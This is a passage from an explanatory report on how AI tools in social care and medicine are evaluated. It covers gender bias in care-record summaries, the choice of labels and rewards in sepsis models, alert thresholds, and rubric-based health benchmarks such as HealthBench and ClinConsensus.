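| Equality | Change only the person's gender or ethnicity and compare the drafts |
| Choice and control | Change only what the person wants and see whether the plan changes to match |
| Dignity | Ask people who draw on care to mark any wording they would object to in their own records |
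| Openness about limits | Compare the supplier's stated limits with the errors that care staff find |
| Paid involvement of care workers | Inspect contracts and payments |
| Wellbeing | Ask the person, some weeks after the plan starts |

Developers could run the checks for equality, choice and dignity before release and use them to choose between models. The wellbeing check is slower and costs more, and its result depends on the staff and the building as well as the software. But it comes closest to measuring what the person receiving care wants. If developers use only the quick checks, a tool could pass them all without improving anyone's life.

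### What happens when a model summarises a care record

Rickman (2025), of the London School of Economics, has already run the equality check on real records in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*. The records were social workers' descriptions of the needs of older people in one London local authority, written between 2010 and 2020. A language model rewrote each description with the gender reversed. After removing texts in which gender affected the content, such as those mentioning domestic violence or a mastectomy, Rickman had 617 matched pairs.

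Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019, and the other two, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, from 2024. If a model treats men and women alike, its summaries of each pair should differ only by chance.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Gemma used 15,065 words about physical health in the men's summaries and 14,391 in the women's, a gap of about 5%. For mental health, the counts were 3,623 and 3,351, a gap of about 8%. Gemma used the word "disabled" 19 times, 18 of them about men. Rickman also searched for diagnoses the models had made up and found only 18 in about 1.6 million opportunities, so Gemma was mostly leaving out women's problems rather than inventing problems for men.

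The 5% gap is an average, and some pairs differed far more. In one, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, poor mobility and no care package. It described an otherwise identical woman as independent "despite her limitations" and able to look after herself. A care manager with one free appointment that week would probably visit the man first. A later visit to the woman might correct the impression, but she would have waited longer, and a manager who never saw the full notes might offer her fewer hours of help.

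The older models sometimes chose different facts for men and women. When BART summarised notes about a person with dementia, poor sight and a history of falls, it wrote that the man had made friends and enjoyed singing, but that the woman needed support to stay safe and to prevent "wandering". In another pair of summaries, only the woman's said that she made unwise decisions about her care. A sentence like that about the resident who walks to the garden could lead staff to question her capacity or stop her going out.

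The study covers only older people in one part of London, and the texts were under 500 words, while a full care record can span decades. Rickman measured the wording of summaries, not the care people then received. The models are also old, so the results are weak evidence about the tools on sale in 2026. But two models released in the same year gave different results, so a council can't assume its tool is fair because another one was. Rickman published the code, so anyone with access to care records can repeat the test.

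Some evidence suggests similar problems in care planning. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, GPT-4 wrote 9,600 nursing care plans for 96 invented patients who differed in traits such as age, income and education. The plans' content varied systematically with patients' social characteristics.

Many social workers now use AI to record and write up their conversations. The Christian policy charity CARE reports in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 85 local authorities use such transcription tools for social care. The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and published the main investigation of these tools in February 2026. The researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland during 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice service on social care law.

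Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that nearly all the social workers found the tools helpful. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), written for the institute, says that the tools could give social workers much more time with people, but that unchecked outputs could have serious consequences. CARE describes false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. Such a warning could lead to an intrusive intervention, and staff who read the record later may take it as something the person said. The interviews show that errors happen and why they matter, but can't show how often they occur.

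Councils' own evaluations are unlikely to answer that question. Eichler (2026), in *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, reports that these evaluations put efficiency ahead of results for people, and that social workers' views of the tools' accuracy varied widely. Councils and suppliers likewise told Lacey in the summer of 2026 that time savings are fairly easy to measure, while independence and fairness are harder. Lacey's briefing draws on six interviews and a meeting of 54 people and isn't a formal study, but its account of what to check is useful. Councils should check the transcript and the summary separately for important omissions, bias and disrespectful language. They should also distinguish what the person said from what the AI inferred and what the social worker concluded.

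A government blog post, *Developing evidence standards for digital technologies in adult social care* (2026), says that much of the evidence on these technologies comes from suppliers and that there is no shared way to judge quality or impact.

### Who should write the criteria

Someone has to decide what goes into the rubric for the woman who walks to the garden. Her daughter may want staff beside her at all times. The care home may agree, because relatives or inspectors could blame it if she breaks a hip. The council that pays for her place may not want to fund the extra staff time. The care worker may know that nobody is free before breakfast, so promising supervision would in practice keep the woman in her chair.

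Suppliers will write the criteria for a good output if nobody else does. Green objects that AI companies have adopted the language of care without any guarantee that their products deserve it, which she calls "care-washing". She wants caregiving communities at the centre of governance. Some suppliers accept part of this argument. Person Centred Software's *Responsible AI Statement* says that technology companies can't define responsible AI alone and promises to involve care workers and people who draw on care in design and testing.

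People who draw on care have the best claim to decide what a good output is, because the plans are about their lives. But a consultation easily misses those with the greatest needs. *The AI in Social Care Summit 2025* (Rivers, 2025) quotes Peter Zein, who advises Kent's council from his own experience: "AI is okay if you can talk or use your fingers". People also want different things. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026) sorts attitudes to AI notes in care assessments into four types, from enthusiastic to resistant.

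These disagreements remain even when everyone is brought together. At the 2025 summit, a consultant who had helped write the white paper argued that people should share more personal data because the benefits of personalised care are worth the risks. Kate Hamblin, who directs a research centre on care, countered that people can't meaningfully consent when it's unclear how their data is used.

It would help to have different people set different parts of the standard for a good care plan. The resident should set the plan's aims, with help from someone who knows her well if she needs it. A group like the Oxford one could write the criteria that apply to everyone, such as respectful language. Legal duties, including those on mental capacity, should limit what any of them can choose. Payers have a legitimate interest in cost, but cost should be reported separately, so that a plan can't earn points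 for independence merely by cutting someone's hours of care. Lacey's contributors also wanted technology to support the right amount of care, which is sometimes more than a person currently gets.

### Whether dignity can be scored

Many people in social care would object to putting a number on dignity. Green argues that care is a relationship, made up of presence, trust and small acts of recognition that no technology can replicate. On this view, a rubric can only score words. A model trained on it might learn to put "with dignity" in every care plan, while staff still talked to each other at breakfast as if the resident weren't there.

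The text still matters, although the objection is right about what a score of it can show. Disrespect in a record is often easy to recognise. In one of Rickman's pairs, T5 generated text in which the man was reluctant to accept cream for a rash, while the woman "refuses care" and is abusive. A panel of people who draw on care could mark down that wording without first agreeing on a definition of dignity. They would sometimes disagree, and a developer should report how often, not just their average score.

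Refusing to score dignity also has a drawback, because councils and suppliers will still score tools on something, at present usually the time they save. A tool can score well on time saved while leaving a woman's illnesses out of her record.

The rest requires asking people. The Oxford project's guidance includes "I" statements, which people who draw on care can use to check whether technology is being used responsibly. A care home could go through them with residents a few weeks after introducing a tool and compare the answers with the tool's scores. For residents who can't answer questions, staff or relatives who know them well would have to watch their reactions instead, and the home would need to allow time for that.

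## Labels, rewards and alert thresholds in predictive models

A predictive model's goals come from choices made before it produces a risk score. The developer picks the label, which is the recorded result the model learns to predict. If the model recommends treatments, the developer also decides which results earn a reward. The vendor or the hospital then sets the score at which staff get an alert. Nobody can check the score itself for disrespectful wording or for whether it reflects someone's wishes.

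### Cost as a label for need

US health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) compared Black and White patients who had the same risk score from one widely used program. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker and had more signs of uncontrolled illness.

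The program had learned to predict what a patient's care would cost. Cost partly reflects need, because ill people use more care, but it understates the need of Black patients in the US. They have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on other patients who are just as ill.

Suppose two patients both have diabetes and heart failure. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, sees a doctor twice a year and costs $5,000. A model trained to predict cost gives the second patient a lower score, and its cost prediction is correct. If there is one place on the extra-help programme, the first patient gets it. If the developer changes the label to the number of long-term illnesses, a model trained on the same records gives both patients the same score.

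Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients picked for extra care by more than half. Removing it would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures don't measure how much the help would improve patients' health.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the problem because it compares predicted costs with actual costs. Cost is the right label for an insurer planning next year's budget, but it was the wrong one for health systems that used the score to decide who needed care. A label based on illness is better for that purpose, though it misses conditions that no clinician has diagnosed.

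### Survival as a reward

Some models also recommend treatment. Much of this work concerns sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. Intensive care doctors treat it partly with fluids through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain.

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned doses from the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They split each stay into four-hour periods and sorted patients' measurements into 750 states. Each period had 25 possible treatments, combining five dose levels of fluid with five of vasopressor. The reward was 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if the patient had died. The software estimated which combination led to the most points in each state from the records alone, without trying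 doses and observing the results.

The developers then tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the US. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. The developers estimated that its policy would earn an average of 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. An average of 84.5 would mean that about 8% of patients would die, whereas 16.4% actually died in hospital. Changing the doses of two treatments is unlikely to halve deaths, so the estimate was probably too optimistic.

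Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician paper, show in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* how such learning can go wrong. They trained a similar system with a reward for survival, and it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors usually treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment had a poor average reward. Hardly any of these patients had gone untreated, so the system had almost no data on how badly that would turn out.

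*How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a 2019 critique that raised the same danger: doctors' usual treatments for severely ill patients have consistently low rewards, while a rare treatment can look good by chance. The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that they had limited it to decisions doctors made relatively often. More than two-thirds of its suggestions matched what doctors had done in at least 5% of similar cases, which leaves up to a third below that level. The developers called the system a proof of concept and said they had not set out to publish a medical device.

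### What a reward for survival leaves out

A reward that arrives only at the end of a patient's stay gives little information about any single decision. Gottesman and colleagues note that a stay in their data could include up to 20 decisions but had only one outcome. If a patient dies after 19 good decisions and one bad one, the record doesn't show which was bad. Software can identify the bad decision only by comparing many similar patients, and few patients receive the same sequence of treatments.

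The reward is also the same 100 points for every survivor, whether they walk home or leave hospital dependent on dialysis. Many patients would care a great deal about that difference.

Developers therefore often add rewards before the final outcome. *medR* (2026) lists the standard options for sepsis: survival alone, the SOFA organ failure score, or both combined. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021), adding an intermediate reward brought the software's choices closer to those of doctors. This suggests that doctors also work towards short-term goals, but it doesn't suggest that the new choices were better for patients.

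Combining rewards means deciding how much each result is worth. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* uses a reward of +15 if the patient has no kidney injury within three days of surgery and −15 otherwise, and subtracts 1.75 for each period of low blood pressure during the operation. Avoiding a kidney injury therefore counts as much as avoiding about 17 such periods. A surgeon or a patient might reasonably weigh them differently.

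### A mixed reward tested in other hospitals

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. The patients were already receiving norepinephrine, another drug that raises blood pressure. Every hour, the software decided whether to add vasopressin. Its reward combined death in hospital with blood pressure, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose and changes in lactate, a blood measurement that tends to rise in shock.

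The developers trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

| | Doctors | Software's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower, after adjustment for differences between patients. The odds of needing dialysis or similar kidney support were also lower, but the odds of needing a ventilator were the same.

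This is stronger evidence than a test at the hospital that supplied the training data, but it depends on how the developers weighted the reward. The link with mortality was no longer statistically significant when they gave every part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour periods instead of one-hour periods.

The reward may also have favoured vasopressin too directly. The drug raises blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, and the reward gives credit for both. Starting it could therefore earn points even if the patient benefits in no other way, which may partly explain why the rule recommends it for 87% of patients. However, the rule's estimated advantage over doctors held when the researchers looked only at deaths.

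Other differences between patients could also explain the result. The records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors got it under control, and the researchers calculate that a moderately strong unmeasured factor could account for the whole association. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care specialist quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautions that the study doesn't show software making these decisions better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before anyone uses it at the bedside.

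The test also covered only US hospitals, and practice varied widely even among those. The norepinephrine dose at which doctors typically started vasopressin was about four times as high in the Pittsburgh hospitals as in the California ones. The study had no data from low- or middle-income countries, where some hospitals may not be able to get enough vasopressin to follow the rule.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to reward recovery as well as survival. They used a language model to score each stay at a Boston hospital from 1 to 5, based on the summary doctors wrote when the patient left or died. Patients who died got 1 or 2. Survivors got 3 if they were left with severe complications, 4 for a partial recovery and 5 for a good one.

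The researchers then trained a second model to give each four-hour period its own reward, so that stays with higher scores would have higher totals. If two stays have totals A and B, the model's probability that the first went better is

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, this is 88%. Training gave more weight to pairs of stays whose scores were further apart and whose summaries contained more information about sepsis. Treatment software that learned from these rewards was associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock than software that learned from outcomes alone. Mortality was similar. The findings also held on outside data.

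Like the other results, these come from old records. The scores also depend on what doctors choose to write, and doctors know how the stay ended and may describe their own care favorably. What counts as a good recovery at a Boston hospital may not match what patients elsewhere need before they can manage at home.

### Choosing when to alert

A model that only predicts risk still needs a cut-off for alerting staff. A low cut-off catches more sick patients but produces more false alarms. Net benefit puts the two on one scale:

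net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP is the number of true positives (alerts for patients who have the disease), FP is the number of false positives (alerts for patients who don't), and t is the risk at which the site would act. As in the derivation of the treatment threshold, t/(1 − t) is the harm of acting unnecessarily divided by the benefit of acting when it is needed. A site that acts at a 10% risk accepts nine false alarms for each true one, and at 25% it would accept three.

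Suppose a vendor sells an alert with a fixed cut-off. Among 1,000 patients, it produces 80 true positives and 300 false positives.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at which the site would act (t) | 10% | 25% |
| Weight on each false positive, t/(1 − t) | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| Calculation | 0.08 − 0.30 × 1/9 | 0.08 − 0.30 × 1/3 |
| Net benefit | +0.047 | −0.02 |

At site A, where a nurse already on the ward might respond with a quick check, the alert is worth as much as finding 47 sick patients per 1,000 with no false alarms. At site B, where staff might have to call the only doctor away from other patients, acting on the alert does more harm than having no alert.

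Net benefit is above zero when the share of alerts that are right is higher than t. In this example, 80 of 380 alerts (21%) are right, so the alert helps any site that would act at a risk below 21%. To be worth using, it should also do better than treating everyone. *Predicting sepsis prognosis using deep learning with routine biomarkers* uses decision curve analysis, which calculates net benefit across a range of values of t so that each site can look up the result for its own threshold.

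Developers more often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients across all cut-offs, but a hospital uses only one or a few. The AUROC also does not account for how common the disease is or how much harm a false alarm does. Sites A and B could have the same AUROC. *Transforming sepsis management* therefore recommends measuring the share of cases caught and the share of alerts that are correct at the cut-offs clinicians would use.

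### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Independent tests were often disappointing. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so an alert may come after a doctor already suspects an infection. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version also used the same fixed predictor weights at every hospital.

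The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, can learn from each hospital's own records. It also has a new label, based on Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four. To compare the versions, they set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

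| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Cut-off score | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If both sites would act at a 10% risk, the estimated net benefit is about 0.026 in Oregon and 0.006 at MetroHealth, which reverses their AUROC ranking. If all four sites would act at 15%, the alert would do more good than harm everywhere except Michigan, where it would do more harm than good. Michigan could reduce false alarms by raising the score cut-off, but it would then miss more cases. Scores also aren't comparable between sites, since a cut-off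 of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan and a cut-off of 37 caught the same share at Emory.

These figures count each visit once, but the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours, so only 3% to 5% of alerts would be correct. At such a low risk, a brief check by a nurse may be worthwhile, but starting antibiotics probably isn't. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more accurate.

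During a patient's first hour, the model's scores are unreliable without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before one was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital with slower blood tests could find the alert less useful than the table suggests. All four health systems had also retrained the model on their own records, so the results don't show how it performs without retraining. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the old one.

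The new label has a weakness similar to the cost label's. To count as sepsis in this study, a case needed signs of organ failure, a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If staff never recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having had it. Wong and colleagues found no major unexplained differences in accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But they measured accuracy against the same label, so their audit couldn't show whether staff miss sepsis more often in one group than another.

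An alert can also make its own prediction look correct. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, that patient may meet the definition of sepsis as a result. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new model came into use, which suggests that this effect was uncommon. Doctors could check more directly by reviewing the full records of a sample of patients, including some who never received antibiotics.

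## Writing a setting into an evaluation rubric

A hospital can check a sepsis prediction against the patient's later record, but a language model's advice to a nurse or a parent can't be checked this way. Evaluators therefore often score free text against a rubric, a set of several criteria, as McKinney, Vu and colleagues explain in *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026). The criteria can include local facts, such as which tests a clinic has, so a rubric is a direct way to build a setting into a test.

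### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It contains 5,000 simulated conversations about health, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Some of the conversations came from software and others from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries helped build HealthBench, and that its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria.

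A second model acts as the grader. It receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, decides whether the reply meets that criterion, and then moves on to the next. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The score for one reply is:

score = (positive points earned − penalties) / (all positive points available)

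A reply that earns every positive point and no penalty scores 1, and a bad enough reply scores below 0. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the last step as averaging the scores over all conversations and limiting the average to between 0 and 1. Since the limit applies only to the average, a harmful reply keeps its negative score and lowers the average.

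Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that outsiders can run, lists seven themes and the number of conversations in each.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Adapts to local conditions and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Handles ambiguous symptoms and changing evidence |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Suits the user's level of knowledge |
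| Context seeking | 594 | Notices missing information and asks for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises emergencies and directs the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Writes or organises clinical records |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives the right amount of detail |

Global health, context seeking and expertise-tailored communication are the themes that most directly test fit to a setting, and together they make up 52% of the conversations. Each criterion also belongs to one of five axes: completeness (39% of criteria), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). Some accuracy criteria may also depend on the setting, so the 16% for context awareness probably understates how much the setting counts. Still, a developer could raise the overall score substantially by making replies more complete without making them fit local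 conditions any better.

HealthBench also comes in smaller versions, and scores on different versions aren't comparable. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 and uses only criteria for 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 46.5% on the full set and 90.9% on Consensus, and traced a published score of 88% to Consensus. A hospital that sees "88% on HealthBench" in a sales brochure should ask which version the vendor used.

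### A feverish child in a clinic without a laboratory

Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic in a region with malaria asks a language model what to do for a three-year-old with a fever. The clinic has rapid malaria tests but no laboratory. Answer A tells the nurse to do the rapid test before treating, names danger signs and recommends a drug on the national list. Answer B names the same danger signs but recommends a blood film for malaria, a blood count and a blood culture, all of which need a laboratory. The rubric here and its weights are invented.

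| Criterion for the clinic | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rapid malaria test before treating | +8 | Yes | No |
| Names danger signs, such as fits or being unable to drink | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses a drug on the national list | +3 | Yes | No |
| Orders tests that the clinic can't do | −6 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 16/16 = 1.0 | −1/16 = −0.06 |

Answer B could be sensible if the same child arrived at a large hospital in the same country. The malaria criterion should then accept a blood film as well as a rapid test. The blood count and culture should earn points because they may reveal a bacterial infection that a malaria test would miss.

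| Criterion for the hospital | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for malaria, by any method, before treating | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Names danger signs | +5 | Yes | Yes |
| Chooses a drug on the national list | +3 | Yes | No |
| Orders a blood count and culture | +6 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 16/22 = 0.73 | 19/22 = 0.86 |

Answer B is now ahead, though neither answer has changed. Somebody also has to choose the weights, because B wins at the hospital only if the blood tests are worth more than the three points for the drug.

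The nurse's message also has to say that the clinic has no laboratory. If it doesn't, the rubric should give credit for asking what tests are available, or for advice that covers both cases, such as "do a rapid test, and if you have a laboratory, send a blood culture too". Under the clinic's rubric, one grader might count that advice as ordering an unavailable test and another might not, a difference of 6 points out of 16. Adding "without offering an alternative" to the criterion would resolve the ambiguity.

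Points earned can also offset penalties. An answer that does everything right at the clinic but also orders the laboratory tests scores 10/16, or 0.63. That seems fair when the nurse can ignore the extra tests, but it would be much less fair if the penalty were for a dangerous dose. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the upper throat, GPT-5.1 had the highest average score of the models tested, but 14.6% of its answers contained a major error under the rubric. A clinic choosing a model should therefore see the rate of serious errors as well as the average score.

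### ClinConsensus and the minimum number of criteria

Unlike HealthBench, which tries to cover many countries, *ClinConsensus*, from the Chinese company Alibaba, covers only China. Its physicians wrote rubrics for 2,500 Chinese cases with the help of 73 general criteria. Several of these apply only in China, and an answer could follow European advice fully and still fail all of them. Under these criteria, a system should prefer Chinese guidelines, then East Asian ones, before those for other populations. It should also avoid drugs that China's regulator hasn't approved, send patients to the right level of hospital and help them find out what public insurance covers.

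Every case has exactly 30 criteria, each worth the same, and an answer that meets fewer than 10 gets no credit. From 10 upwards, the score is:

score = (criteria met − 9) / 21

Meeting 10 of the 30 criteria earns 4.8%, meeting 15 earns 28.6% and meeting all 30 earns 100%. This scoring is meant to stop a model from earning credit for scattered correct remarks. That matters because the 11 models in the study met 60.2% of the general criteria, such as those on clear communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of the criteria about the case itself.

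The threshold comes from answers that physicians at leading hospitals wrote for 285 of the cases. A separate group marked these answers, which met an average of 10.19 criteria. The median was 9, so at least half of the answers would have scored zero. The physicians may well have known more than they wrote down. The threshold is not a minimum standard of care, as the benchmark's designers say.

The threshold lowers the scores considerably but doesn't change the ranking of the 11 models. GPT-5.2 met 52.1% of the criteria and scored 32.9%, and Grok 4.1 Fast met 39.6% and scored 17.8%. A buyer would choose the same model with or without the threshold. A developer's priorities might change, though, since improving an answer from five criteria to nine doesn't raise its score.

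*ClinConsensus* has no penalties and leaves penalties for unsafe advice to future work. Under its scoring, an answer that tells the rural nurse to order a blood culture would at worst miss a criterion, which would lower its score as much as missing a criterion on tone.

Building a test this specific is expensive. Each case took a physician about 8 to 16 hours to write and another 2 to 4 hours to review, and the whole set cost roughly 1.6 million yuan. The designers removed cases on which older models did well, so scores are lower than they would be on everyday questions.

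### HealthBench Professional and the length of answers

OpenAI's second benchmark, HealthBench Professional, covers work that clinicians bring to a chatbot: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations written by physicians in 50 countries to 525 tasks (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026, in *MDIA*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the tasks come from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. A score of 48% therefore doesn't mean that a model gets about half of routine requests wrong.

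| System | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| MDIA, which runs on Google's Gemini models | 62.7% | TietAI, its developer |
| KMed-31B, with extended reasoning | 59.2% | NAVER, its developer |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, which runs on GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | OpenAI, its developer |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1% | OpenAI, its developer |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | OpenAI |
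| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7% | OpenAI |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1% | OpenAI |

The top three scores are too close to rank, and the developers may not have calculated them in the same way. For example, they may have given their systems different amounts of the conversation. In 22% of the tasks the user writes more than once, but a standard testing script passes on only the last message. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco passed on the whole conversation, MDIA's score rose by 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the grader. Omitting earlier messages is a particular problem when testing whether a system adapts to its setting. If the nurse mentions the missing laboratory in the first message and asks about treatment in the second, a system that receives only the second has no information about the laboratory but still loses points for ordering a blood culture.

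Another difference is length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, so the official procedure for HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for length. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the adjustment applies to each answer before averaging. To use invented numbers, if an answer lost 0.03 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, a 4,000-character answer would lose 0.12. On the clinic's malaria rubric, the extra text would have to add about two points out of 16 to offset that loss.

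Some developers don't make this adjustment. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean technology company NAVER reports that its model had the highest HealthBench Hard score of those it compared, at 51.5% with extended reasoning. NAVER didn't adjust any of these scores for length. The 59.2% in the table above is also unadjusted, so NAVER's small lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians means little. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also give a scoring formula without a length adjustment, although they designed MDIA to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters.

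Length may matter less on other tests. In *ClinConsensus*, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was only 0.056, and it rose to a still modest 0.212 after the researchers accounted for differences between models and cases.

A length adjustment with a single rate for all 525 tasks can't suit every setting. A nurse with a full waiting room needs a short answer, while a specialist preparing for a difficult case may want every option and its evidence.

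Answer length may partly explain why physicians do so badly on these tests. On the original HealthBench, physicians writing without AI scored 13%. When they could see and edit answers from OpenAI's April 2025 models, they scored 48%, and the models alone scored 49%. A doctor replying to a colleague leaves out what the colleague already knows, and may lose points for each omission. A claim that a model outperforms doctors can therefore mean that it includes more of what the rubric lists, which is useful in some settings and a nuisance in others.

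*Knowledge-Graph Grounding* reports that HealthBench's own "ideal" answers also score only about 47% on the full test, and concludes that the benchmark is very hard. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% on the same test, though with a different grader. If models can beat the ideal answers, the rubrics probably require more than a single good answer would contain.

### Rubrics for one patient's notes

What a clinical note should contain depends on the patient's history, the specialty and the habits of the practice. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) therefore used each case's own rubrics. They tested Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical product that listens to appointments and updates the patient's record. Twenty clinicians supplied 1,646 rubrics, two for each of 823 cases, and most rubrics had about five weighted criteria.

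Each clinician compared three to five notes for the same case and picked the best and the worst before writing a rubric. A grader model then used the rubric to score each of those two notes three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was higher than the highest score for the worst. Of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians wrote, 3,060 passed.

This check shows that software can apply a rubric as its author intended, at least for notes that differ a lot. But keeping only the rubrics a grader can apply may filter out judgments that are hard to put into words. The clinicians said that treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what were the hardest things to turn into criteria, so the evaluation could give these less weight.

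The researchers also had o3 write one rubric for each case, at about $0.02 each, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. To test whether the cheaper rubrics were good enough, they ranked ten notes per case with each rubric and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Median agreement (tau) | Two clinicians' rubrics | A clinician's and o3's |
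|---|---|---|
| Four earlier versions of Hyperscribe | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Three later versions | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

With the later versions, o3's rubrics agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other, partly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less than before. The median score had risen from 84% to about 95%, and it is hard to rank notes that are all good. Another likely reason is that the later notes differed in ways that o3's criteria happened to pick up. Shah and colleagues think instead that o3's rubrics got better at ranking notes as clinicians do, but o3 wrote only one rubric per case, so the rubrics can't have improved between versions.

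The agreement isn't very high in any of these comparisons. If no notes tie, a tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put 71% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The rubrics also measure only whether a note records the visit accurately, not whether the care was right. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model could write the malaria rubric. To write it, the model would at least need to know what the clinic has in stock.

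### Disagreement between physicians and errors by graders

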